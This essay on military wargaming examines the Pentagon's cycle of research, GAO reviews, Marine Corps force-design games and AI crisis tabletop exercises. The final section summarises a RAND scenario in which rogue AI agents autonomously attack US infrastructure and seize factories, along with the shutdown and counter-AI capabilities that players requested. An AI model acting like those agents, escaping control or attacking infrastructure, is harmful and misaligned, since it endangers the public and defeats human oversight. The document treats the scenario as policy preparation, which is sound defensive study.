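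Compton's best reply is that a historian's events really happened. In a game, a fleet sinks because of a rule or an umpire's decision, and an explanation of the admiral's mistake is worthless if the rule was wrong. Rubel favours the historical approach but concedes much of this. Clausewitz thought that the outcome of a real battle could reveal the influence of factors no critic could identify, but in a game, whatever remains unexplained may be only a roll of the dice. Rubel also gives more weight to the outcome of a game with fixed rules, which is the kind Compton required. Umpires who are free to decide the outcome sometimes start from the situation the sponsor needs for the next move and work backwards to a battle that would have produced it.

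The best reply on Perla's side is that some serious errors can be found only by asking why a decision was made. The Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000 began on the brink of war. Its players used networked computers to make rapid decisions, struck first and won a crushing victory, and the official report praised the speed of command that the network allowed. Rubel, who watched the game, thought the victory depended on a small group of experts who played the national leadership. The game's directors had pressed them to decide quickly and aggressively, which real leaders might well not do. Even a perfectly accurate model of the network or the weapons might not have revealed this.

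Each standard suits a different part of the same game. If an after-action report states that missiles sank a carrier, an analyst should check the hit rate with a model or test data. If it states that the admiral turned back for fear of starting a wider war, the analyst needs the admiral's notes from the time and evidence of how real commanders have behaved. Compton is right that the first kind of statement needs a test, and a team that skips the test may spend weeks interpreting decisions that players made only because of a bad rule. But a model can't falsify the admiral's reason unless someone has put that reason into it.

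Some human behaviour in a game is real enough to count as experimental data, so the scientific standard applies to it as well as to weapons. When players in separate rooms pass orders to each other, they are actually communicating, and an observer can time them and count their mistakes. Rubel notes that researchers have run simple games many times to study command and control, and have obtained valid statistics.

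### When the methods disagree

Disagreement is often more useful than agreement because it shows that at least one method is wrong, or that the methods were answering different questions. Disagreement should also change people's confidence in a claim. If the game and the model independently favour the port claim by 3 to 1 but the trial counts against it by 3 to 1, the claim has a 43 per cent probability of being true, the same as when all three methods agree but share one assumption.

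Wimsatt's main case study comes from evolutionary biology. By the 1970s, researchers had built several mathematical models of group selection, in which evolution favours some groups over others rather than some individuals over others. Almost all the models predicted that group selection would rarely matter in nature. Michael Wade then tested it on laboratory populations of flour beetles and found that it could overwhelm individual selection in the opposite direction under a wide range of conditions. This surprise led him to compare the models' simplifying assumptions. Most differed, but five kept recurring. The agreement between the models had hidden this shared weakness until one experiment with a different method exposed it.

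A military team can look for the cause similarly, by listing what the conflicting methods assumed and changing one difference at a time. Suppose the port game produced a delay of three days and the trial only half a day. The umpire may have underestimated what staff can do with paper records. Or the staff may have known the date of the trial and prepared for it, or the port may have been unusually quiet that week. The team could first replay the game with the umpire using the trial's figure, to see whether the players still hold back the equipment. It could then repeat the trial without warning, during a busy week. Averaging the two delays to get one and three-quarter days would hide the disagreement and match neither result.

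People can also ignore an awkward result, especially when they have no time to change their plans. During the Japanese navy's game before Midway, according to Rubel, someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet while it was attacking the island. The staff seem to have ignored the question, and didn't add more search flights in the direction an ambush might come from. Rubel relies on Fuchida's memoir for this account, so the evidence is not strong.

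### Whether the full cycle leads to better decisions

There is little evidence that organisations make better decisions by using the full cycle than by using one method well. Perla and colleagues support their case with the interwar Navy and Halsey Alfa, the Naval War College research group. Compton points to the influence of the Pentagon's own studies. These examples show that officials sometimes used the results, but an influential study can still be wrong. Advocates also chose the examples, and they had good reason to choose a navy that won its war.

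Curry (2020), in *Professional wargaming*, examined a sample of declassified games, from British War Office rules of 1896 to recent games about Ukraine, and found significant errors. Curry still considers such games invaluable, but uses the errors to warn against overconfidence in their predictions. The errors suggest that games need checking by other methods. They don't show that models and exercises would have caught the mistakes, since those methods also have errors.

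No published study seems to have compared the full cycle with a single method on the same problem. Comparing past projects wouldn't show which works better, because an organisation that can afford games, models and exercises probably also has more time, better staff and more interested leaders. A fairer test would give several planning teams the same problem and budget, and randomly assign each team to use only a model, only games or the whole cycle. Independent judges could then score the plans in an exercise against an opponent who is free to do anything.

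Such a test would be expensive for a war plan but feasible for a smaller task, such as reopening a port after a cyber attack. The organisers would need a fair number of teams, because with only a few, one talented planner could decide the result. They would also have to keep the scoring exercise separate from the exercises that the full-cycle teams use to prepare, or those teams would have practised for the test.

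## Why the cycle breaks down and who should run it

Pentagon officials and outside wargame providers who spoke to GAO for its 2023 review all described wargames as one part of a cycle of research, or of a "campaign of learning". Yet the Pentagon has struggled since the end of the Cold War to connect its games with its models and exercises. People in the field disagree about whether to blame those who run the games, those who pay for them or senior leaders.

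### The decline after the Cold War

In *Can the Cycle of Research Save American Military Strategy?*, Pournelle (2019), a retired naval officer who had worked in two of the Pentagon's main analysis offices, blames the cycle's breakdown on a loss of leadership. Pournelle writes that the Office of the Secretary of Defense ran many wargames during the Cold War and used them to inform other offices' analysis, which helped produce truly different designs for the armed forces. Budget cuts, a drive for efficiency and uncertainty about the main enemy then weakened leaders' support. Some offices kept doing their part, but nobody directed them, and each discipline went back to working separately.

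The article says little about how this happened. Its main example of Cold War success is the Navy's Strategic Studies Group. GAO's *Defense Strategy* (2019) gives a fuller history. In the 1990s each service made its own assumptions about future wars, which tended to favour the forces it already wanted. Donald Rumsfeld, who became defence secretary in 2001, had no objective way to decide whether the Navy's request for ships was a better use of money than the Air Force's request for fighters.

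In 2002 the Pentagon therefore set up a system of shared scenarios, later called Support for Strategic Analysis. Three offices each supplied part of each scenario. The policy office described a threat and the assumptions to use. The Joint Staff, which works for the country's most senior military officer, wrote a plan for fighting it and listed the major forces. The Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation office (CAPE) then estimated the exact numbers and types of units, in a product called the Detailed View. The services were supposed to start their own studies from these scenarios and explore alternatives.

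The system became too detailed to maintain. The services wanted precise data for their campaign models, and a single Detailed View took one to two years to build and approve. RAND's *Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense* (2016) traces the trouble to 2011, when CAPE's director ended its campaign modelling. CAPE stopped building Detailed Views in 2012, and the Joint Staff stopped producing its plans in 2015. Pournelle says senior leaders had withdrawn by 2014, which is roughly right, although the Joint Staff 's withdrawal came slightly later. The services kept adapting the old scenarios on their own, so their results were no longer comparable.

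Even when the system worked, the services rarely used it to question their own plans. Officials told GAO that the services feared bold analysis would endanger their forces, and had used their part in writing the scenarios to include their favourite units. All four services tended to assume that their units would be highly ready for war, although GAO had reported in 2018 that rebuilding readiness would take four years or more.

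In one exception, the Air Force tested different rates of buying F-35 fighters and found that it could reduce risk by keeping the rate steady instead of raising it and spending the savings on munitions.

Timing made this worse. Pournelle complained that the Joint Staff and the services assessed forces only after the budget process had chosen them, when it was too late to consider real alternatives. CAPE officials likewise told GAO that they had little time for analysis during the annual budget review and couldn't use it to examine major trade-offs between the services. Congress did make the Navy get three alternative fleet designs from three sources, but Pournelle saw no significant effect on the Navy's 30-year shipbuilding plan.

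By 2019 the three offices were largely working separately. "Everyone has taken their analytical ball and gone home," Chris Dougherty, a former Pentagon adviser, said in *Pentagon calls for 'urgent change,' but lacks strategic analysis process* (Bertuca, 2019). RAND had advised the Pentagon to replace the system instead of repairing it, and to use simpler analysis for early decisions.

### Robert Work's attempt to revive wargaming

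In 2015 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, tried to rebuild the wargaming part of the cycle. He wrote in a memo that the military's ability to hold wargames had "atrophied", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*. In *Revitalizing Wargaming is Necessary to Be Prepared for Future Wars*, Work and Selva (2015) thought many of the games themselves were quite good, but complained mainly that nothing directly linked the games' insights to the department's spending programmes. Offices didn't share results with each other or with senior leaders, so the people who could act on a finding usually hadn't heard of it.

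Work and Selva, who was vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced three remedies:

- a central repository of wargame results, which already held more than 250 games by December 2015;
- a Defense Wargaming Alignment Group, to tell wargamers what senior leaders wanted to know and send the findings back to them;
- more involvement of allies in the games.

The Pentagon also created a Wargaming Incentive Fund. GAO reports that the fund received $10 million a year and paid for about half of the requests, mostly with awards of $200,000 to $500,000. At that size, $10 million would cover 20 to 50 awards a year.

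Five years later, demand for wargames was still high. *Is the Department of Defense Making Enough Progress in Wargaming?* (Wong and Heath, 2021) describes "frantic years" of conferences to give basic experience to officers whose superiors had suddenly told them to run a wargame. Three-quarters of the repository's users had looked at games that their own organisations hadn't sponsored, which suggests that some results were reaching new readers. But entries often lacked the basic information about design, scenario and findings that an analyst would need to test anything.

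Wong and Heath also found that too many games were single events. In some, participants took a fixed scenario and presented a plan, with no opponent or adjudication. Wong and Heath argued that this was planning rather than wargaming. Staff were also scarce. In a 2018 survey of the combatant commands, only one of the ten that replied planned to set up its own wargaming team. The others gave the work to people who already had another job, or hired contractors.

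Work's reforms therefore produced more games and some sharing of results, but much less of the link to spending decisions he wanted. One reason may be that games were meant to inform the budget while staying outside the budget process. Work and Selva wanted this separation so that "natural bureaucratic forces" couldn't subvert the games, and the alignment group was supposed to bring the insights into the budget process. CAPE's Adam Winkleman made a similar argument in 2019 about the effort to reunite the three analysis offices. He told Bertuca that it was hard to get people to be open "if you're holding the budget over" them. A congressional staffer replied that discussions among smart people had to lead to something, and that decisions about forces eventually become budget decisions.

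Both had a point. A service that might lose a programme has a reason to hide a bad result, but a result that never reaches the budget office can't change what the Pentagon buys. One compromise would be to let teams play and fail in private, then set a fixed date for the budget office to respond to the main findings.

### The 2019 argument over responsibility

The October 2019 exchange over how to judge wargames was also an argument about who should run the cycle. Compton blamed the providers, meaning the federally funded research centres (which include CNA and RAND), contractors and universities that run games for the Pentagon. Compton thought they sold a service in which they gathered experts, ran the game and reported what had happened, while the Pentagon needed "analytical ownership", in which someone designs the research as a whole, combines games with other methods and explains the result.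 One provider told its client that it would run wargames as it saw fit, and to Compton's knowledge no outside provider had asked what the Pentagon required. The Pentagon responded by forming its own teams, which carried out the six-month studies that Compton praised.

Perla and colleagues accepted that some wargames were bad but thought Compton had blamed the wrong people. They wrote that CNA had tried to link games to analysis and exercises "when the sponsors of our work have been open to doing so". Providers depend on the government for money and can't decide what it needs to know. The "owners of the problem", such as commanders and the officials who plan spending, have to specify what they want to learn, pay for all the methods and decide what the results mean for them. Perla and colleagues also pointed out that the government had sponsored and led the studies Compton admired.

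Pournelle largely agreed with Compton's criticism, but looked to the Secretary of Defense and his staff for the solution. He thought they should be able to compare alternative forces quickly, often and early in the budget process, using wargames and other analysis. He also wanted the services to use common scenarios. They had already begun to write new ones voluntarily and had finished the first joint plan in six months.

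Perla and colleagues doubted that common scenarios would achieve much, because designers could treat them as a formality and then "drive a truck through" them to reach their favourite issues. GAO's account of the earlier system gives this doubt some support. The services had used their role in writing that system's scenarios to protect their own forces, and they would have the same motive when writing new ones. Common scenarios make studies easier to compare, but someone outside the services has to check the assumptions in them.

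Everyone in this argument had an interest in the answer. Compton worked for the Secretary of Defense's office, Perla and colleagues worked for a provider, and Pournelle directed wargaming at a private research group. Perla and colleagues have the strongest case on who must order the work, because a provider like CNA can't send a fleet to sea to check a finding. Compton's own example supports them. But providers can keep a question log and tell the sponsor which test should come next, and a sponsor can require both in the contract.

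Pournelle's proposal matters most when a problem involves several services, since an admiral can't order the Air Force to test an alternative to its own plans. Relying on senior leaders has a weakness, though, because they leave. Compton began his article by asking what would happen to wargaming now that Work had gone. John Pendleton of GAO told Bertuca that the joint analysis process also had to survive changes in leadership.

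### GAO's 2023 review

GAO looked at the whole system between August 2021 and April 2023, gathering information from more than 50 organisations, including the services, the combatant commands, research centres and contractors. It also observed two large wargames, a training course and a conference. GAO asked 42 organisations what their games had cost in the fiscal years 2017 to 2021, and 35 gave figures. These totalled at least $279 million, or about $56 million a year, but GAO warned that the total was incomplete and unreliable because nobody had to track the costs.

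No office was in charge of all this work. GAO found that the lack of coordination made it hard to learn from earlier games. Organisations didn't have to put their results in the repository unless the Incentive Fund had paid for the game. The repository held nothing classified above secret, and some officials found it hard to use. Several service officials didn't know it existed, and others thought nobody maintained it any more. The Army, the Navy, the Joint Staff and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites, were using or building separate databases. There was no master calendar of upcoming games, so commands often received requests for help at short notice.

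The Pentagon also hadn't assessed the risks of relying on outside providers. Strategic Command ran nearly all its own games, while Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight a war with China, relied almost entirely on research centres and contractors. Eight of the 11 combatant commands told GAO that they lacked the resources they needed for wargaming. The Naval War College could meet only about 40 per cent of the demand for its games.

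Outsiders can bring expertise that the military lacks, but they often have trouble getting classified information. In one game, a research centre couldn't properly judge the players' moves because it didn't know about certain underwater capabilities. Officials at one command suspected that an aerospace contractor had used a game to promote systems it was selling. Games run inside the Pentagon can also be biased, since staff may not want to embarrass their superiors.

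No service had a standard course or qualification for wargamers. Officials had particular trouble finding people who could play the enemy well. Poor enemy play affects the rest of the cycle, because an analyst may spend months modelling a move that a real opponent would never make.

The review is good evidence of how the system was organised, but GAO relied heavily on interviews, and commands that say they need more staff have an obvious interest in saying so. GAO also didn't measure whether better data or training led to better decisions.

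One of the games GAO observed shows that a sponsor can keep a line of research going. In May 2022, more than 200 people played a Navy game about supplying forces under attack in the Pacific. It was the second of three games for the same sponsor, the Navy's deputy chief for readiness and logistics, and its designers used the results of the first game and of two related CNA games. The Navy learned that the most useful investments, many of them fairly cheap, gave commanders more flexibility. But this was a series of games, and the sponsor would still need models and exercises to show how well those investments would work.

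GAO made ten recommendations, and the Pentagon agreed with all of them. GAO's follow-up record, which covers events through at least December 2025, lists three as implemented and seven as open.

| Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Assess the use of inside and outside providers | Open: the National Defense University was to do this, but GAO has had no update |
| 2. Deal with any risks or gaps found | Open: depends on the first recommendation |
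| 3. Set department-wide standards for sharing wargame data | Open: the Pentagon paid for a study, but GAO has had no update |
| 4. Choose an organisation to keep a master calendar | Open: waiting for the same study |
| 5. Require organisations to report planned games | Open: waiting for the study and the choice of organisation |
| 6. Army: evaluate standard training and qualifications | Open: full implementation depends on more money |
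| 7. Navy: the same | Implemented: qualifications in 2023 and a two-week course in 2026 |
| 8. Marine Corps: the same | Open: the Corps expects its new wargaming centre to standardise training |
| 9. Air Force: the same | Implemented: education and certification requirements |
| 10. Space Force: the same | Implemented: education requirements |

A single service could carry out each of the three completed recommendations. The five recommendations that need action across the department all remain open and depend on just two studies. This fits Pournelle's argument that the cycle needs direction from above the services.

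The Pentagon has made more progress on joint analysis, at least formally. GAO has closed all three recommendations from its 2019 report because the department created an Analysis Working Group in 2021 and issued standards for analysis in 2022. The standards call for studies to compare several options and test important assumptions. But the Pentagon also gave the group much of the unfinished work on wargaming, so creating it doesn't guarantee that the offices will share their results.

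### The Marine Corps' force design games

The Marine Corps says it bases its recent reorganisation on a process much like the cycle of research. For a RAND report on how the Corps could improve its wargames, Wong, Bae and colleagues (2019) interviewed staff at other wargaming centres, who stressed that games had the most impact as part of a series, a cycle of research or some other broader process. This is the opinion of people who run games. Wong and colleagues advised the Corps to keep connecting wargames to decisions about equipment and spending. They suggested starting with cheap improvements, such as better training for existing staff, before paying for new buildings.

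That year General David Berger, the new head of the Corps, began a reorganisation called Force Design 2030. The Corps gave up its tanks and much of its cannon artillery to create lighter units that could spread out along coasts and fight an enemy navy. Defense News' *Marine wargames offer a look at the future and fuel dissent* (2024) reports that Berger had watched a series of worrying wargames while commanding Marines in the Pacific from 2016 to 2018. They convinced him that the Corps would lose to China if it didn't change.

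Ambler and colleagues report that the Corps held 20 major wargames in the first two years of the reorganisation. According to the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory's *Wargaming Division*, the division has run or supported 31 since 2019 and identifies findings to explore in experiments with real forces. General Eric Smith, Berger's successor, calls the process a "virtuous cycle": the Corps develops a concept, plays a wargame, tries the idea in the field and uses what it has learned.

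Scott Moore, a retired Marine officer who observed the laboratory's games as a contractor from 2016 to 2021, told Defense News that the Corps had decided on its cuts without any supporting wargames. Berger's 2019 guidance had already set the direction and said that games would "rapidly produce solutions" in line with it. Smith answers that the Corps would make no progress if it waited for complete proof, because rivals are modernising and administrations change. Moore and Berger could both be right, because the Pacific games may have shown that the Corps had a problem without testing whether giving up tanks was the best response.

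Moore also said the games assumed away the hardest parts of the plan. In the games, Marines were already in place when the war began, landing craft reached the shore without trouble, local people helped with food and supplies, and the enemy failed to detect the units. He said players "never were allowed to test" these assumptions. Another participant compared the games to a play that starts with everyone on stage, and asked how they had got there.

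Supporters reply that the early games were meant to answer other questions. Leo Spaeder, a logistics officer who worked at the laboratory, acknowledged that some had made "very, very unlikely and very favorable" assumptions about supplies, but said this soon changed. By 2024 at least 40 per cent of the wargaming division's games over three years had focused on logistics.

A game can reasonably take supplies for granted so that players can concentrate on something else. In the cycle, another game, model or exercise must then test that assumption before anyone relies on the result. Smith said he becomes interested when 17 "data points" line up, but 17 games that all start with the Marines safely in place would not show how to get them there. Outsiders can't tell how often this happened before the Corps made its cuts, because most detailed results are classified. In 2022 the Corps directed its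 laboratory to publish unclassified summaries of the main games.

Ambler and colleagues criticise the Corps, and the Pentagon in general, for never setting out the order in which such games should happen. They propose five games, each with its own question:

1. Will there be a new problem that today's forces can't handle?
2. Can an existing way of fighting deal with it, or does the service need a new one? The designers play two games with the same forces and compare the old approach with the new one.
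3. Could today's forces carry out the chosen approach, and where would they fail?
4. What would new equipment, training or organisation have to do to fill those gaps?
5. Which of the available solutions would work best for the people who have to use them?

The order is meant to stop a service from choosing a solution before it understands the problem. In the third game, for example, designers shouldn't give players new weapons, because the aim is to find every place where the existing forces fail. If supplies are part of that game, it could expose the kind of weakness Moore described. Co-author Travis Reese has worked on Marine Corps games since 2017 and defended the early ones in Defense News, so this criticism comes partly from an insider.

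The framework gives models and exercises a smaller role than Perla and Branting did. Ambler and colleagues want other analysis to check the first game, but measurement becomes central only in the fourth game, and trials of real prototypes usually come after the fifth. A service could spend years on a concept before discovering at sea that crews can't carry it out. Nobody has yet shown that using the five games in this order leads to better forces.

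It is also unclear who would enforce it. The Pentagon recently abolished its joint system for approving military requirements and told the services to validate their own, in line with problems chosen at the joint level. That gives more responsibility to the services, which GAO found reluctant to test alternatives. Ambler and colleagues suggest that the Pentagon reconvene Work's alignment group to consider their framework. The group seems to have lapsed since GAO's 2023 review, when it still held monthly calls.

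### Signs that a cycle has broken

A sponsor or analyst can use this checklist to look for trouble in a project.

| Sign | Likely cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can say who will pay for the next model or exercise. | No one with authority over all the methods is directing the work. | The Pentagon after the Cold War |
| The analysis will arrive after the budget decision. | The schedule leaves no time to consider alternatives. | The Pentagon's annual budget review |
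| The shared scenario is out of date before people can use it. | It contains more detail than the questions require. | CAPE's Detailed View |
| Every study supports the forces that the sponsor already plans to have. | The sponsor could lose money or units if an alternative did better. | The services' use of shared scenarios |
| The decision came first, and the games only fill in the details. | Leaders think they can't afford to wait for the research. | Moore's account of the Marine Corps' cuts |
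| The same convenient assumption appears in game after game. | Nobody has the job of testing what the games leave out. | Supplies in the early Marine Corps games |
| The report describes the play but contains no claim that anyone could test. | The provider is selling an event, and the sponsor hasn't asked for more. | Compton's complaint about providers |
| Designers can't find the rules or results of earlier games. | Sharing is voluntary, and the databases aren't connected. | The wargame repository |
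| The provider sells something that the game could make look good. | The sponsor hasn't dealt with the conflict of interest. | The aerospace contractor's game |
| People run games on top of another full-time job. | The organisation has no dedicated posts for wargamers. | Most combatant commands in the 2018 survey |
| One official can end the work by leaving or losing interest. | The work has no permanent office or budget to protect it. | The end of CAPE's campaign modelling in 2011 |

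## What AI tabletop exercises pass on to analysts

Research groups have held hundreds of tabletop exercises about crises caused by artificial intelligence. Outside analysts seldom observe these exercises, so their follow-up work depends on the reports the organisers publish.

RAND runs a large series of tabletop exercises called "Day After AGI". People define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, differently, but one common definition is AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. In October 2025 Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours each, the runs averaged 13 or 14 players. RAND now reports hundreds of runs on its web page *"Day After" AGI Games*.

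### How RAND turns a discussion into findings

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail. A run lasts two hours, with 10 to 16 players who need no preparation. RAND kept the format short so that it could repeat each scenario with many different groups. It wanted a wide range of players because so little is known about what AGI would do.

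In many runs, the players act as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis, and they discuss their aims and the courses of action that their imaginary staff have prepared. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players discuss it again. At the end, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first decisions. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis.

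A notetaker records each run. RAND analysts who watched the runs then compare the notes and sort their contents into key issues, capabilities and playbooks. A key issue is a judgement that the players' advice depended on. A capability is something the players wished the government already had, and a playbook is a plan they wanted to have ready.

These categories give a government a useful list of things to build or write, but they leave out some of what an analyst needs. None is for surprises, which Bartels considered the best guide to further research, and Smith and colleagues don't mention asking players beforehand what they expected to happen. Notetakers also record capabilities that the discussion only implied, so a reader can't always tell whether the players asked for something or a RAND analyst inferred it.

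RAND also writes both turns in advance. In Robot Insurgency, the second turn begins with rogue AI agents spreading around the world, whatever the players recommended in the first. By Perla and Branting's definition this is not a wargame, since the players' decisions don't affect events.

### The Robot Insurgency runs

In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, a huge cyberattack hits robots, drones, self-driving vehicles, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have begun to take over factories and do not communicate.

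RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The groups differed a great deal.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior government leaders | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

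Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. In the third run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, mostly junior ones. Smith and colleagues often report how many runs a topic came up in, but not which ones. For example, players in two runs discussed how the public would react. That might reflect experience of real crises if these were the runs with the most former leaders, but readers can't tell whether they were.

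The players mainly wanted to find out who had attacked. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to discourage further Chinese action, for instance near Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The government could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time.

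The scenario made this concern almost inevitable, because RAND had withheld the attacker's identity and listed that uncertainty among the first turn's decisions. The concern is therefore weak evidence that attribution would be the main problem in a real crisis. The conflict between the responses is more informative, because it shows the harm that misidentifying the attacker could do. The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

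Other key issues were whether more attacks were coming, which machines and infrastructure the government could disconnect, what side effects emergency measures would have, and what a rogue AI might want. To deal with them, the players asked for:

- a way to shut down selected systems, in cooperation with the companies that make and use them;
- a team that could analyse an AI model quickly, trace its origin and judge whether an attack was deliberate;
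- options for deterring other countries from taking advantage of the crisis;
- a means of counterattacking the AI, a subject on which RAND has since published a separate technical study;
- communications that the AI could not compromise;
- backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care;
- a private channel to the Chinese government for discussing rogue AI.

They also wanted playbooks for public messages, diplomacy, shutting down infrastructure, continuing AI research during a cyberattack, and fighting an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks. They disagreed about the public messages. Some thought the government might ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

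An analyst could sort the requests by the kind of work they need, as the Norwegian team did after its games. A list of vulnerable infrastructure mostly requires an inventory. Analysts could use an economic model to estimate the side effects of a shutdown and a trial to test whether operators can carry one out. The intentions of an imaginary AI are much harder to study, because the players had only the scenario's description of it.

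### Turning a key issue into a question

RAND's first key issue is "Who, exactly, did this?" In the cycle of research it would have to become something an analyst could answer, such as:

"When an AI agent attacks a power company's network, can a government team tell within 48 hours whether the agent acted alone or a state directed it?"

This wording specifies the target, the people, the deadline and the two explanations they must choose between. The 48-hour figure is invented, but the players had to give advice before the scenario's officials found the answer a week later, so a slower team would have been too late. A trial could use a copy of a power company's network. Researchers would use an AI agent to attack it 40 times. People would direct the agent in 20 of the attacks, and it would act alone in the other 20. The government team would see only the evidence left on the network.

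Suppose the team correctly blames a state for 18 of the 20 directed attacks, but also blames one for 6 of the 20 in which the agent acted alone. It is right in 32 of 40 cases, or 80 per cent, but 6 of its 24 accusations, a quarter, are false. The share of false accusations matters more than overall accuracy to a president deciding whether to confront China.

The result also depends on how common each kind of attack is. If agents acted alone nine times as often as states directed them, three-quarters of the accusations would be false at the same error rates. The agency that would use the team could add the question to a question log, along with the rate of false accusations it could accept.

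The trial would show whether quick attribution is possible, but not whether it would change anyone's advice. The original exercise couldn't show this either, because all four groups began without knowing that a rogue AI was responsible. RAND could test it by running the scenario with several similar groups and telling half of them at the start. If the informed groups gave much the same advice as the others, faster attribution would be worth less than the players thought.

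### The promised reruns and synthesis

RAND planned something close to this second test. Smith and colleagues wrote under "Next Steps" that they would rerun the scenario with better-developed courses of action. Players might have a way to trace the attack quickly, or start in a country that had already invested in protecting its infrastructure. They might also criticise playbooks RAND had written beforehand. RAND wanted to learn which capabilities would be most important to develop.

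This exploratory design is sensible and would connect one round of play to the next. The plan doesn't specify dates, the number of runs or who is responsible. More than a year later, RAND does not appear to have published a rerun of Robot Insurgency. Some of its hundreds of runs may have used a revised version, but outside analysts can't use the results until RAND publishes them.

Comparing a rerun with the original is also becoming harder. RAND set the scenario in late 2025 and early 2026 and told players to assume that technology and its weaknesses had not changed much. That period has passed, so a rerun would need a later date and probably more capable AI. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action during the first four runs, without listing them in the report. If a new group with quick attribution made different choices, the cause could be the attribution,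 the updated technology or the players, so RAND would need new groups without quick attribution for comparison.

Smith and colleagues also promised to combine results from different scenarios, to see which capabilities would be useful in several kinds of crisis. RAND has partly done this. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026) combines results from 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. Both scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society", concern economic and social disruption. The synthesis does not include Robot Insurgency, so it can't show whether a capability that players wanted against a rogue AI would also help in an economic crisis.

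The headline finding is that disruption from AGI "could outpace every tool the government currently has to respond". Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of a job very quickly. But RAND had written the economic disruption into the scenarios, so agreement among the groups is little evidence of how fast it would happen. The players also could not test the government's tools. An analyst could check one tool at a time, for instance by comparing the number of new claims state unemployment offices can process each week with several possible rates of job loss.

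### Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift

Another RAND scenario comes closer to producing a testable claim. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of it. Players first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading US company announced that it had passed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked for government support.

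The players' advice depended on what they believed about AGI. Those who thought the first country to develop it would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, even if that meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of the US lead to reach an understanding with China.

This suggests that changing officials' beliefs about the advantage would change their policy. The runs don't establish this, because people who already favoured a tougher policy towards China may have been readier to believe in a lasting advantage. RAND could test how the belief affects advice by giving randomly chosen groups different intelligence assessments, one predicting an advantage of a few months and the other of many years. The experiment wouldn't show whether the advantage would really last, which the players wanted the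 government to be able to assess quickly.

In RAND's biological scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 players. The players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They also debated whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

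A model could help estimate the value of early warning, which the players preferred but the exercise didn't measure. If infections doubled every four days, a system that detected the outbreak 12 days sooner would find it at one-eighth of the size. If they doubled every 12 days, it would find it at half the size. The analyst could then compare the benefit with the cost of the system and with other uses of the money. The players' ranking can't replace that calculation, especially since they had just spent two hours imagining a pandemic, which may have influenced their preferences.

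Girven also announced reports on other scenarios, including one called Cyber Surprise, and described the discussions, decisions and "moments of hesitation" in each run as data. These could be valuable for studying how people make decisions. However, the Robot Insurgency report only summarizes them, without the notes from each run or a record of each group's final advice, so other researchers can't check the findings or look for patterns that RAND missed.

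### Three tabletop exercises in Europe

RAND Europe used the same two-turn method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. It worked with the UK government's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers in each session.

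The scenario was about FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had publicly supported and funded its developer, so taking action against the company meant admitting a mistake and harming a business the country had invested in. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. People could download this model and run it themselves, so the government could no longer control its use by pressuring one company.

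The officials wanted agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, reviews of the country's cyber defences, and their own experts to evaluate AI models. They also wanted plans for communicating with the public, international arrangements that could take effect quickly, and better information from developers. Most of these are preparations, much like RAND's capabilities and playbooks.

One finding is that, without a clear threshold for a national crisis, the players spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to one instead of responding. An observer can time this delay. The organisers could give some groups a threshold beforehand and compare how long each group took to make its first decision. They would also have to judge the decisions, because a badly chosen threshold could make ministers act too soon.

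The officials also thought that specific advice for the people most at risk was more useful than general warnings or silence, but no members of the public took part. Analysts could test this by sending different warnings to real companies during a cyber drill and counting how many follow the instructions. In their summary, Shamir and colleagues set out priorities for governments but do not assign anyone to test them.

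Analysts could also compare how officials in the three countries responded to the same scenario. If French officials protected the national company more than Dutch officials did, for example, analysts could ask whether the difference came from law, industrial policy or the personalities in the room. The summary combines the three sessions, which makes the common themes clear but hides any differences between countries.

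### Intelligence Rising

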